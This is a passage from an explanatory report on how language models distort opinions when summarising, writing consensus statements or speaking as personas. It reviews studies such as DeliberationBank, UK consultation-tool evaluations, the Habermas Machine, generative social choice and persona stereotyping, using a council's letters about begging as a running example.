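Sentiment is also a crude measure of framing. "Begging frightens children" and "the town is failing its poorest people" are both negative, but they frame the problem differently. The measure of emphasis is limited too, because many reviewers put their verdict first, and a good summary should draw on it. A summary would be more likely to drop the shelter condition from a letter that opened with support for the ban and gave the condition later than from the resident's letter, which puts both in one sentence.

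All four models were small or old even in 2025. Alessa and colleagues did not test whether the changes affected readers. None of the 18 remedies they tried fixed every problem.

### Should a summary say what readers would infer anyway?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee hold summaries to the wrong standard, because an abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, while people read a summary to find out what a result means. Scientists generalise much more freely in their discussion sections. If participants reported lower anxiety after a treatment, a summary with the phrase "reduces anxiety" may only match what most readers would have concluded. Grawitch also used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's article. The shifts to broader claims did not reliably appear, though Grawitch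 treats this as an anecdote.

Peters and Chin-Yee agree that some generalisations are justified and did not try to judge which ones. They compare each summary with its source because the user asked for a summary of that source.

The objection is most convincing for changes of tense, since laypeople read past-tense findings broadly anyway. It is much weaker for dulaglutide, because readers couldn't infer from the abstract's conclusion that the drug is safe. Readers can still generalise from a summary that keeps the qualifications, but they can't recover the limits from the broad claim alone. The doctors' digest shows that a short summary can keep to the scope of its source, although Grawitch would reply that it too belongs to a cautious genre.

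Only 7 of the 240 experts in the generics study chose the bare generic as the best way to report a finding. So many scientists would probably object to seeing their own results reported that way, which would meet the first part of the test for oversimplification.

### From scientific findings to opinions

The case for letting a summary draw inferences is weaker when the text expresses an opinion. A reader can check a broad claim about a drug against other research, but only the resident can say whether they would accept a ban without a shelter.

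The rates for scientific papers don't transfer directly to the resident's letter, however. The letter is already in the present tense and recommends something, so two of Peters and Chin-Yee's three changes hardly apply. The third could affect the remark about gangs, if "some of my neighbours say" became "neighbours say". Their coding also has no category for summaries that drop an "only if".

The subject may also matter. Belem and colleagues found fewer changes of certainty in sentences from radiology reports (13 to 38%) than in scientific findings (38 to 75%). They suggest that models have seen many general claims stated confidently but have no standard wording for one patient's scan. If so, models might distort a letter repeating familiar arguments about begging more than one about a particular junction, though this is a guess.

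Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested opinions more directly, using 112 debate propositions such as "We should increase fuel tax". They prompted a model to write a short argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model then read the argument, without seeing the original instruction, and picked the position it expressed. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the two strong positions at least 98% of the time, but "agree" and "disagree" only about 14% of the time. It classified roughly 82% of these moderate positions as strong. All nine models made moderate views stronger more often than they made strong views moderate.

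The model wrote the text it then interpreted, so this was not a test of summarising. A short argument written to order may well sound more one-sided than a real person's letter. To check whether the exaggeration came from the writing or the reading, nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon AI. When the model had started from "disagree", the majority of people never read the argument as strong disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently did. The exaggeration in these cases arose in reading, which summarising also requires. When the model had started from "agree", all 20 arguments opposed abandoning AI, so the error arose in the writing. Both results come from a single proposition.

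Ordinary people also express doubt less formally than scientists do, and models may remove informal doubt as padding. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of speech from Japanese YouTube videos about health. The summaries tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. The resident's "I don't know whether that's true" is a conversational hedge, and without it their remark about gangs would be an accusation.

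## Summaries of many opinions: whose views drop out

A summary of many letters can describe the common views correctly and still leave some people out. Suppose 100 residents write to the council about begging near schools, and each gives one reason for their view.

| Reason | Residents |
|---|---|
| Begging frightens children | 50 |
| The pavements are too crowded at home time | 30 |
| Gangs take the money | 12 |
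| People have nowhere to go until the shelter opens | 5 |
| Pupils harass the people who beg | 3 |

A summary with room for three reasons would probably keep the three most common, which cover 92 of the 100 residents, and leave out the other two. If each resident scored the summary 1 for including their reason and 0 for leaving it out, the average would be 0.92, even though eight people would give it 0. Adding the fourth reason would raise the average by only 0.05, and adding the fifth by 0.03, so someone who picks summaries by their average score would hardly notice whether the rarest reasons were there.

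The council might notice, though. The fiftieth letter about frightened children adds little to the first few, but the council may not have known about harassment by pupils, which the school could deal with without a ban. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) similarly notes that because people choose whether to respond to public consultations, the number who mention a theme doesn't show how common it is among the public, and that a common theme need not matter more to the decision.

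### How 18 models summarised public opinion

Researchers built DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings, to test summaries like these. It includes 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five were yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

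Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and read model-written summaries of the first group's opinions, rating each summary on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives |
| Neutrality | Whether it is balanced and unbiased |
| Policy approval | Whether policymakers should use it to make decisions |

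The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a given person would rate a summary. It produces four scores between 0 and 1 from the question, one person's opinion and the summary. The researchers then had 18 models summarise sets of 10 to 300 opinions, and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion in its set.

The models' average scores across the four dimensions ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5 and two Claude 4 models scored slightly lower than GPT-5-Mini. The scores look low partly because the raw scale runs from −1 to 7, so 0.55 and 0.62 correspond to about 3.4 and 4.0. If one raw point equals one step on the raters' five-step scale, as seems likely, the typical summary fell between "neutral" and "slightly good". All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so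 current ones may do better.

Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to use larger sets well. But the average might level off even with a perfect summariser. A random sample of 100 opinions has about a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 3% of the population. Further opinions mostly add rarer reasons, which barely affect the average. The low scores for sets of ten are harder to explain, since a model could list all ten opinions. Perhaps the judge gives higher scores to summaries that sound comprehensive.

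The order of the opinions made no consistent difference when two models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions. Opinions near the start of a list were represented no better than those near the end, although the study's abstract mentions order as a possible source of bias.

### Two ways to define a minority

To find out whose views the summaries missed, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about AI in people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

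One way to identify people with minority opinions was to ask whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who answered yes counted as the minority, and those who weren't sure counted with the majority.

The other way used embeddings. The researchers first grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic. Within each group, they looked for opinions that were unlike those around them, using a measure called the *local outlier factor*:

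> outlier score ≈ average density around the 20 nearest opinions ÷ density around the opinion itself

Density is high where opinions lie close together. A score well above 1 means that an opinion is more isolated than its neighbours. For tariffs, the researchers treated the tenth of opinions with the highest scores within each stance as the minority. This identifies people who hold an ordinary position for an unusual reason. Counting positions would miss them.

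The two methods of identifying minority opinions mostly picked out different people. They agreed on fewer than 10% of the opinions that either one classed as a minority view. One person who felt in the minority was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, but many others said the same. Another thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. That reason was rare, but the person didn't consider their opinion unusual.

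Both kinds of minority scored lower on representativeness. The table shows how far their average fell below everyone else's.

| Group | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual embeddings | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Opinions picked at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The random groups were the same relative size as the embedding minorities, so a small group does not score lower just because it is small. The researchers also applied the embedding method to all ten original questions. The gap averaged 0.036 and fell between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, so switching models would hardly have helped. Enríquez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeliberationBank, call preserving minority perspectives at this scale a "non-trivial demand".

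### Whether such small gaps matter

On the raters' scale, a gap of 0.036 is roughly 0.3 of a step, and 0.08 is 0.6 of a step. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart overall. The typical minority gap is about half the difference between GPT-5-Mini and a model small enough to run on a phone.

The same average gap could also describe very different summaries. They might represent every minority view slightly less well, which would do little harm, or they might represent most minority views well but leave a few out. If leaving out a person's view lowers their score by 0.25, or two steps, a gap of 0.036 would mean that summaries leave out about 14 more of every 100 minority views than of every 100 majority views. The figure of 0.25 is invented, but the published averages fit either case.

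Some omissions are harmless, but embeddings can't be used to identify which ones. One opinion with an unusual embedding came from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha, and leaving it out would change few policymakers' decisions. Harassment by pupils is just as rare a reason in the council's letters, but leaving it out could change what the council does.

A more basic doubt is how well the judge matches people's own ratings. Its scores for representativeness had a correlation of 0.50 with those ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so they account for about a quarter of the variation. General-purpose models did worse. GPT-5 reached 0.42 after seeing five examples, and the others stayed at or below 0.40. On the other three dimensions, the trained judge's correlations were between 0.42 and 0.49, and no general-purpose model got above 0.36.

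A judge that is often wrong about individuals can still compare large groups well, because errors in both directions cancel out unless the judge tends to underrate one group. The researchers note that people who feel in the minority often write with less confidence. If DeliberationJudge gave hesitant or unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contained, it would produce a gap even for a perfect summary. The random groups can't rule this out, because their members were no more hesitant or unusual than anyone else. A better check would be to have people with minority views rate the summaries themselves.

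The judge also performs much worse on unfamiliar topics. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its rank correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. The council would need to collect ratings from residents before it could rely on the judge to check a summary of letters about begging.

The direction of the result is fairly convincing because it holds for 18 models and two quite different definitions of a minority, but its size is much less certain. The result also comes from a single plain prompt, so it is unclear whether a different prompt, such as one asking for views by frequency, would narrow the gap.

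### How government tools compare with human readers

Consultation tools usually list themes first, officials edit the list, and the tools then match each response to it. A view can drop out during the listing or the matching. Such tools are now spreading to local planning. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026) describes a pilot backed by the UK's housing ministry, which hopes to free planning officers for work that needs judgement.

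The Department for Transport tested the first step of its tool, CAT, on 11 questions for which people had already written lists of themes. Without seeing the lists, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes, or 75%. The share it found ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. Half of the themes CAT produced matched nothing on the human lists. Some of these may have been invented or trivial, but others may have been real themes that people missed. The department used another language model to decide which themes matched, and this adds some error to the figures.

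The 75% figure is hard to judge because the department found no study in which separate teams of people had independently written themes for the same responses. A second team might also miss a quarter of the first team's themes.

In live consultations, CAT found 90% of the themes on the final lists. But officials had made those lists by editing ones that CAT produced, so the 90% partly reflects how much of CAT's work they accepted.

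The second step has a human baseline. Evaluators often measure it with an *F1 score*, which combines two proportions. *Recall* is the share of the correct themes that the tool found, and *precision* is the share of the tool's themes that were correct:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer thinks a letter mentions both the shelter and gangs, and the tool lists only gangs. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67.

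In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the Incubator for AI, a government team, used this score to test its own tool, Consult, which might have labelled the resident's letter "agree". In a consultation on disability benefits and employment support, 125 people checked the tool's themes for 87,738 responses. Consult's average F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and pairs of reviewers gave identical themes for 65%.

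These figures don't show that Consult is more reliable than a person, because the comparison favours the tool. Every reviewer started by editing Consult's answer, so the tool differs from a reviewer only where that reviewer made a change, while two reviewers can differ wherever either of them did. If two people independently left 73% of the answers unchanged, both would leave the same answer unchanged only about 53% of the time, and they would agree on the rest only where they made the same edits. Starting from a suggested answer can also make people more likely to accept it, and the median check took only 19 seconds.

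Another part of the evaluation shows how much the scores depend on the test. Consult also processed responses sent through a campaign website. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In a later round, when one person reviewed each response, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the overall result encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson et al., 2025) gives an F1 of 0.76 for the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

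CAT's evaluation included a fairer test, in which people matched responses to themes without seeing the tool's answers. CAT's F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.93 when people edited its work. The department also used *Cohen's kappa* and a related measure, which adjust agreement for chance, to compare CAT with people. Without that adjustment, two readers who ticked almost no themes would agree nearly all the time, because most themes are absent from most responses.

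| Comparison | Two people | CAT and a person |
|---|---|---|
| All ten questions with a human baseline | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| One question on transport strategy | 0.77 | 0.60 |

CAT did about as well as people overall, but eight of the ten questions used crowdworkers as the human readers. The transport strategy question is the only one where the department's own researchers worked without seeing CAT's answers, and on that question they agreed with each other more than CAT agreed with them. This is weak evidence that experts do better, because the human figure comes from just 50 responses, but it does make the department's description of CAT as "comparable to human experts" look optimistic.

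### Rare views in large consultations

Average scores could be good even when results for rare views were poor, as with the council's letters. The Incubator for AI checked whether reviewers' edits changed how themes ranked by frequency, and found that themes moved by half a place on average. But it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because a small change in their numbers could move them many places. This check would have left out the three letters about harassment by pupils.

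Reviewers could mark a response "None of the above" if it made a real point that the list of themes didn't cover. They did so for 4.5% of responses in the main round, or about 3,200. Consult itself didn't have this option. The Incubator reasonably takes the low figure as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, but the 3,200 responses could contain many uncommon themes.

Reviewers also added 19,047 matches between responses and themes and removed 6,498. By their judgment, Consult missed themes more often than it assigned them wrongly, though the reviewers may have been generous in adding matches. The evaluation doesn't report whether the missed matches were mainly for rare themes.

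Both teams checked whether their tools served some groups worse than others. The share of responses that fitted no theme was 4.41% for people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% for those who didn't. The Department for Transport found no consistent differences by age, education, ethnicity or main language on three questions, though it had recruited all the respondents through an online research site. These results are reassuring about groups, but they don't show whether the tools keep rare opinions, which could be lost equally often among disabled and non-disabled people.

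Besides its main themes, CAT lists "golden insights", a category meant for views that only a few people may have mentioned but that could matter for policy. Across 32 questions in live use, the final lists contained 749 golden insights and 480 main themes. CAT had found 90% of the golden insights, but officials had again started from its own list. In the blind test, the department counted rare and common themes together, so the results don't show how many rare ones CAT misses.

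Officials can add a missing theme only if they come across it, and in a large consultation they read only a sample. The department built a calculator for choosing how many responses to read. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, the recommended starting point is a random sample of 120, which has about a 95% chance of including every theme at least once. A rarer view, mentioned in 1% of responses, would appear in 50 of the 5,000, and a sample of 120 would miss all 50 about 30% of the time.

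The department has officials read every response when a consultation gets fewer than 50, and a council with 100 letters could easily do the same. If 1% of 100,000 respondents mentioned a view, a sample of 120 responses would have about a 30% chance of missing all 1,000 of them.

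## Statements written to win agreement

A *consensus statement* is written to get a group's members to accept it, whereas a good summary matches what people wrote. Vague wording can help win their agreement because it gives nobody a reason to object.

Suppose five residents must send the council one sentence about begging. Two want a ban near schools now, two oppose any ban, and one would accept a ban only after the new shelter opens. They rank four options.

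| Residents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two who want a ban now | Ban now | Keep children safe and help people who beg | Ban after the shelter opens | No ban |
| Two who oppose a ban | No ban | Keep children safe and help people who beg | Ban after the shelter opens | Ban now |
| One who wants the shelter first | Ban after the shelter opens | Keep children safe and help people who beg | No ban | Ban now |

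Nobody ranks the sentence about safety and help first, but in head-to-head votes it beats "Ban now" and "No ban" by three to two each, and "Ban after the shelter opens" by four to one. A fair summary of the five letters would have to mention the dispute about the ban, but the winning sentence omits both the dispute and the condition about the shelter.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that writes consensus statements for small groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their account, proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people used the machine to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending roughly 15 minutes on each.

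1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, usually a position with a justification. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
3. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings with the *Schulze method*, a voting rule. If one candidate would beat every other in a two-way vote, as the sentence about safety does, it wins. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote.
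5. The machine repeats the drafting and the simulated vote to produce several winners. Participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the first statement and the revised one.

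The resident who wants the shelter first could use the critique to complain that the statement leaves the shelter out. The voting rule alone would not protect this resident, because if three of the five had put "Ban now" first, it would have beaten every other option, whatever the other two wanted.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen group member who received instructions and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. These percentages are shares of choices, although *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports them as shares of participants. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more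 strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Professional mediators might have done better, and neither the machine's nor the mediator's statements went through the critique stage.

In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. A further test showed that the critiques themselves helped, since groups ranked revisions higher when the machine was given the critiques than when it wasn't.

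Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their positions before and after the discussions. They measured *group agreement* as the percentage of the group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so this equals one net switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

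Agreement stayed the same when 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement. The statement may not have to come from a machine to increase agreement, though, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when participants preferred the human mediator's statement.

The researchers repeated the main result with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Their system used Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and they collected their data in 2023. In their tests, the system still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model they had prompted but not trained for the task.

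### How much influence minorities had

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line between "no" and "yes". They then calculated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would put each statement at its position. The minority made up 29% of each group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques therefore seem to have raised the minority's influence above its share of the group.

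This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply repeat the majority's position, but much weaker evidence that its statements preserve the minority's reasons. Suppose opinions are scored from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", and the majority averages 0.9 and the minority 0.2. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.70, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.65. "Keep children safe and help people who beg" takes no side, so it might fall near 0.5, which would give the minority a weight of 0.57. By this measure, a statement that avoids the question can appear to give the minority more weight than one that answers its objections. The scale also has no clear place for a condition such as "only after the shelter opens".

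Outside raters judged the statements from the experiment with human mediators and found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority view or summarised the opinions fairly.

Participants' own positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26%.

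### Does approval show shared reasoning?

Critics accept that people liked the statements but question what that approval means. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), asks whether the machine only helps people find "a linguistic compromise" without addressing the underlying tensions. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants never defend their reasons to one another, because each writes alone. Palomo Hernández also disputes the machine's name, arguing that Habermas asked people to be open to agreement but allowed a discussion to end without it, whereas the machine always has to produce a statement.

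The participants' answers after each discussion fit either side's account. In 67% of cases, they said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, and in 60%, they said their view had not changed. These groups must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases a participant whose view had not changed preferred the machine's wording to their own. The machine may have expressed these participants' views better than they could, or they may have liked wording that sounded reasonable.

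Trust in the machine could also have raised its ratings. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a 2025 letter to *Science* that people may have thought the system more objective than its design justified.

Several of the machine's developers discuss its limits in a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. By this definition, a statement could include both the residents' agreement on children's safety and their disagreement about a ban. This partly answers the objection that the machine leaves no room for disagreement, though such a statement would still have to win the vote.

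The reply is also a partial concession, because people can accept a statement in this sense without sharing any reasoning. It fits poorly with the 2024 experiments, which measured endorsement by asking people whether they personally agreed. The essay acknowledges that the original design prioritised fair aggregation of opinions over their substance. It points out that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but a test of what they had understood would be stronger evidence.

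*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also warns that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements from every round. Starting with small groups might keep the early statements specific, but rare views would often have little support at a table. With random seating, a view held by 5% of people would have no supporter at about 60% of the tables and only one at another 32%.

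To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure people's considerations as well as their preferences, before and after they use the machine. The DRI uses both to measure whether people who agree on the considerations also agree on the options. An experiment could assign some groups to use the machine, some to read one another's opinions and some to talk face to face. If the machine raised agreement but not the DRI, the critics' explanation would look more likely. If it raised the DRI as much as conversation did, their case would be much weaker. The 2024 experiments recorded positions and endorsement, which are not enough to calculate the DRI.

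Flechtner uses the DRI and lists the Habermas Machine among systems that assume models can combine perspectives reliably. But its DRI tests involved groups of AI agents, so they don't show how people reason after using the Habermas Machine.

### Several statements instead of one

A council that wants to know what residents think can use several statements instead of looking for one that everyone accepts. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of the same name that produces a set of statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the people. With 100 residents and five statements, each statement would represent 20 residents.

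The method aims for a guarantee called *balanced justified representation*. For n people and k statements, there must be a way to assign everyone to a statement, in groups as equal as possible, that meets this condition:

> No group of at least n/k people could all rate some other statement at θ or higher while all rating their assigned statements below θ.

The symbol θ stands for any rating on the scale, and "some other statement" includes statements nobody has written yet. If 20 residents would all rate "Ban after the shelter opens" as excellent, at least one of them must get a statement they rate as excellent, but the other 19 might not.

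The method builds the set one statement at a time. With 100 residents and five statements, it works as follows:

1. Find the statement that gets the highest possible minimum rating from some group of 20 people.
2. Add the statement to the set and assign those 20 people to it.
3. Repeat with the people who remain.

This produces the guarantee because the 20 residents who want the shelter first all remain available until the method assigns one of them a statement. At that step, it could choose the statement they all rate as excellent. It will choose a different one only if 20 of the remaining people rate that one at least as highly, so whichever of the original 20 residents gets a statement first must rate it as excellent or better.

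Smaller groups have no such protection. If only 15 of the 100 residents wanted the shelter first, the council would need at least seven statements to guarantee them anything. It would need 34 to cover the three people who reported harassment by pupils.

A single statement would be chosen for being acceptable to everyone, and might end up being the sentence about safety and help. With five, each statement has to suit only a fifth of the residents, so it can be more specific. The rating question also discourages vagueness, because residents rate how well a statement captures their viewpoint. Most residents would agree that children should be safe, but few would say that this captures their view on a ban.

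The guarantee assumes that a model can predict exactly how anyone would rate any statement and can find the best possible statement for a group. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions using 100 US residents' views on abortion. On a seven-point scale, its predictions were wrong by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The model had each person's detailed answers and their ratings of four other statements, which is far more than a council would learn from a short letter. The Habermas Machine also relies on predicted preferences, so if it got someone's opinion wrong, it would also get their simulated vote wrong.

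The researchers then used the method to write five statements on abortion and asked another 100 US residents to rate them. They assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". One statement expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship, so the five included at least one conditional view.

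However, when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements and assigned people to them in the same way, 78 gave one of the top two ratings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from offering several statements and matching each person to one that suits them.

Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that would break the guarantee, meaning groups whose members would all have been better represented by a single statement from the other set. The largest such group had five people for their own set and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the 20 needed. This doesn't prove that either set meets the guarantee, because a statement outside both sets might have better represented a group of 20 or more.

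For important decisions, the researchers suggest checking the result with real votes. Participants would rate one another's statements as well as the model's. The organisers would reject the set if a large enough group all preferred one participant's statement in the way the guarantee forbids. The council could then detect a set that ignored 20 residents who wanted the shelter first, provided one of them had written a statement that the others rated highly.

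## Speaking as a member of a group

Summaries and consensus statements start from something people wrote, but a persona prompt can produce an opinion when nobody has written anything. A council that struggles to survey people who sleep rough could tell a chatbot to "speak from the perspective of a person who sleeps rough", ask about the begging ban and get a fluent letter in seconds.

The prompt makes some answers more likely than others but gives the model no new facts about rough sleepers. Three things can then go wrong, and fixing one may not fix the others.

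The first fault is *misportrayal*, where an answer resembles what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say. The letter might dwell on shame and addiction when rough sleepers would have complained about losing their belongings. The second is a loss of variety within the group. A hundred requests might all produce much the same letter, although rough sleepers disagree about the ban like everyone else. The third, which social scientists call *essentialism*, is treating identity as the explanation for everything a person thinks, as if sleeping rough determined even the persona's views on bus fares.

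### Comparing models with insiders and outsiders

Wang and colleagues looked for all three faults. They published their study in a journal in 2025 but ran the models in mid-2023, so the results are for old systems: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from members, 100 from outsiders imitating a member, and 100 from each model.

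They then used six measures, based on shared wording, embeddings and five-point ratings, to check which human answers the models' answers resembled more. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for each question. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

| Identity | What life is like in the US (one question) | Political opinions (two questions) |
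|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Generation Z | not reported | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | not reported | 26 of 48 |

All six measures use the same answers, so 23 of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. The counts also show the direction of the error but not its size. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the researchers found no misportrayal, because identity made little difference to the answers.

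For example, speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well write this. The answer also presents the disability as the source of the opinion, though the two may be unrelated.

The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, the GPT models tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. People rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', which might explain some of the difference. But the embeddings also showed less variation in the models' answers. When asked about life as a non-binary person, models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

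Wang and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first replaced a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre", because online text includes its author's name more often than their race. This usually brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women, but names helped less for White personas. The second was a higher temperature. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense and still matched people only in its number of unusual words and phrases.

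To study essentialism, the researchers asked whether users who only want a wide range of ideas need to mention identity, and found that they don't. Random short biographies usually produced the widest range, and on one model star signs and personality types also did well. A council looking for unexpected objections to its plan could therefore vary the persona's hobbies instead of its race. Identity prompts also affected how GPT-4 addressed people. When commenting on a friend's post, it used openings such as "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

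### How much the wording matters

Later work found the same faults in newer models, but the faults depended heavily on the prompt. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tried nine kinds of prompt on five open models. Some addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some told it to think of such a person, and some presented an interview in which the persona stated their race and gender. The prompts indicated the group with a plain description, a list of categories or a surname with a title.

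The researchers counted *marked words*, which are significantly more common in one group's self-descriptions than in those of White or male personas. Black personas often mentioned "resilience" and "strength", and Middle Eastern ones "faith". Interviews and names produced the fewest marked words in all five models. When an English prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, software classed 98.8% of the self-descriptions as not in English. With the interview format and the same description of the group, it classed none that way.

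Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare with, so fewer marked words do not necessarily mean a more accurate portrait. Using a name may even reduce marked words because the model fails to link the name to the group. Given some surnames associated with Black Americans, models described French people, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste.

Survey questions provide a firmer test because the model's answers can be compared with real ones. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, had an average distance of about 0.14 from the real distribution of answers under most prompts, compared with 0.25 for random answering. The interview format reduced this to 0.12, but only when the prompt stated the group openly. Implying the group with a name didn't help on this test. Two much larger models did worse than random answering. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was good at finding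 a group's majority view, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option.

A positive description can still reduce someone to their group. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,512 personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with descriptions written by people. The models emphasized race and overused culturally coded language, and their positive tone often hid the stereotypes. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with the belief that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful and affectionate, which sounds kind but reduces them to one fixed personality.

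Models don't always flatter groups, however. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, asked five open models and 193 people to rate 50 groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. Here the models gave opinions about groups rather than answering as members of them, so both this result and the earlier one can hold.

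### Do political personas exaggerate party differences?

Many surveys record people's party and opinions, so researchers can check partisan personas against real partisans. They can also check partisans' beliefs about each other, which are often wrong. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Republicans in the United States averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, but Democrats guessed 2.16. Republicans' guess about Democrats was much closer: they guessed 3.96, and the real average was 4.15. A Republican persona based on Democrats' descriptions could badly misrepresent Republicans' views on the environment.

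Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models to place each party on political scales, and used this formula for a stereotype that exaggerates a real difference:

> estimate for a party = (1 + γ) × its real average − γ × the other party's real average

If Republicans really average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3, a γ of 0.5 puts the estimate for Republicans at 6. When γ is 0, the estimate is exact. The models, which included GPT-4, exaggerated the parties' positions more than human respondents did. But they were estimating where a party stands, which is a different task from answering as one of its supporters.

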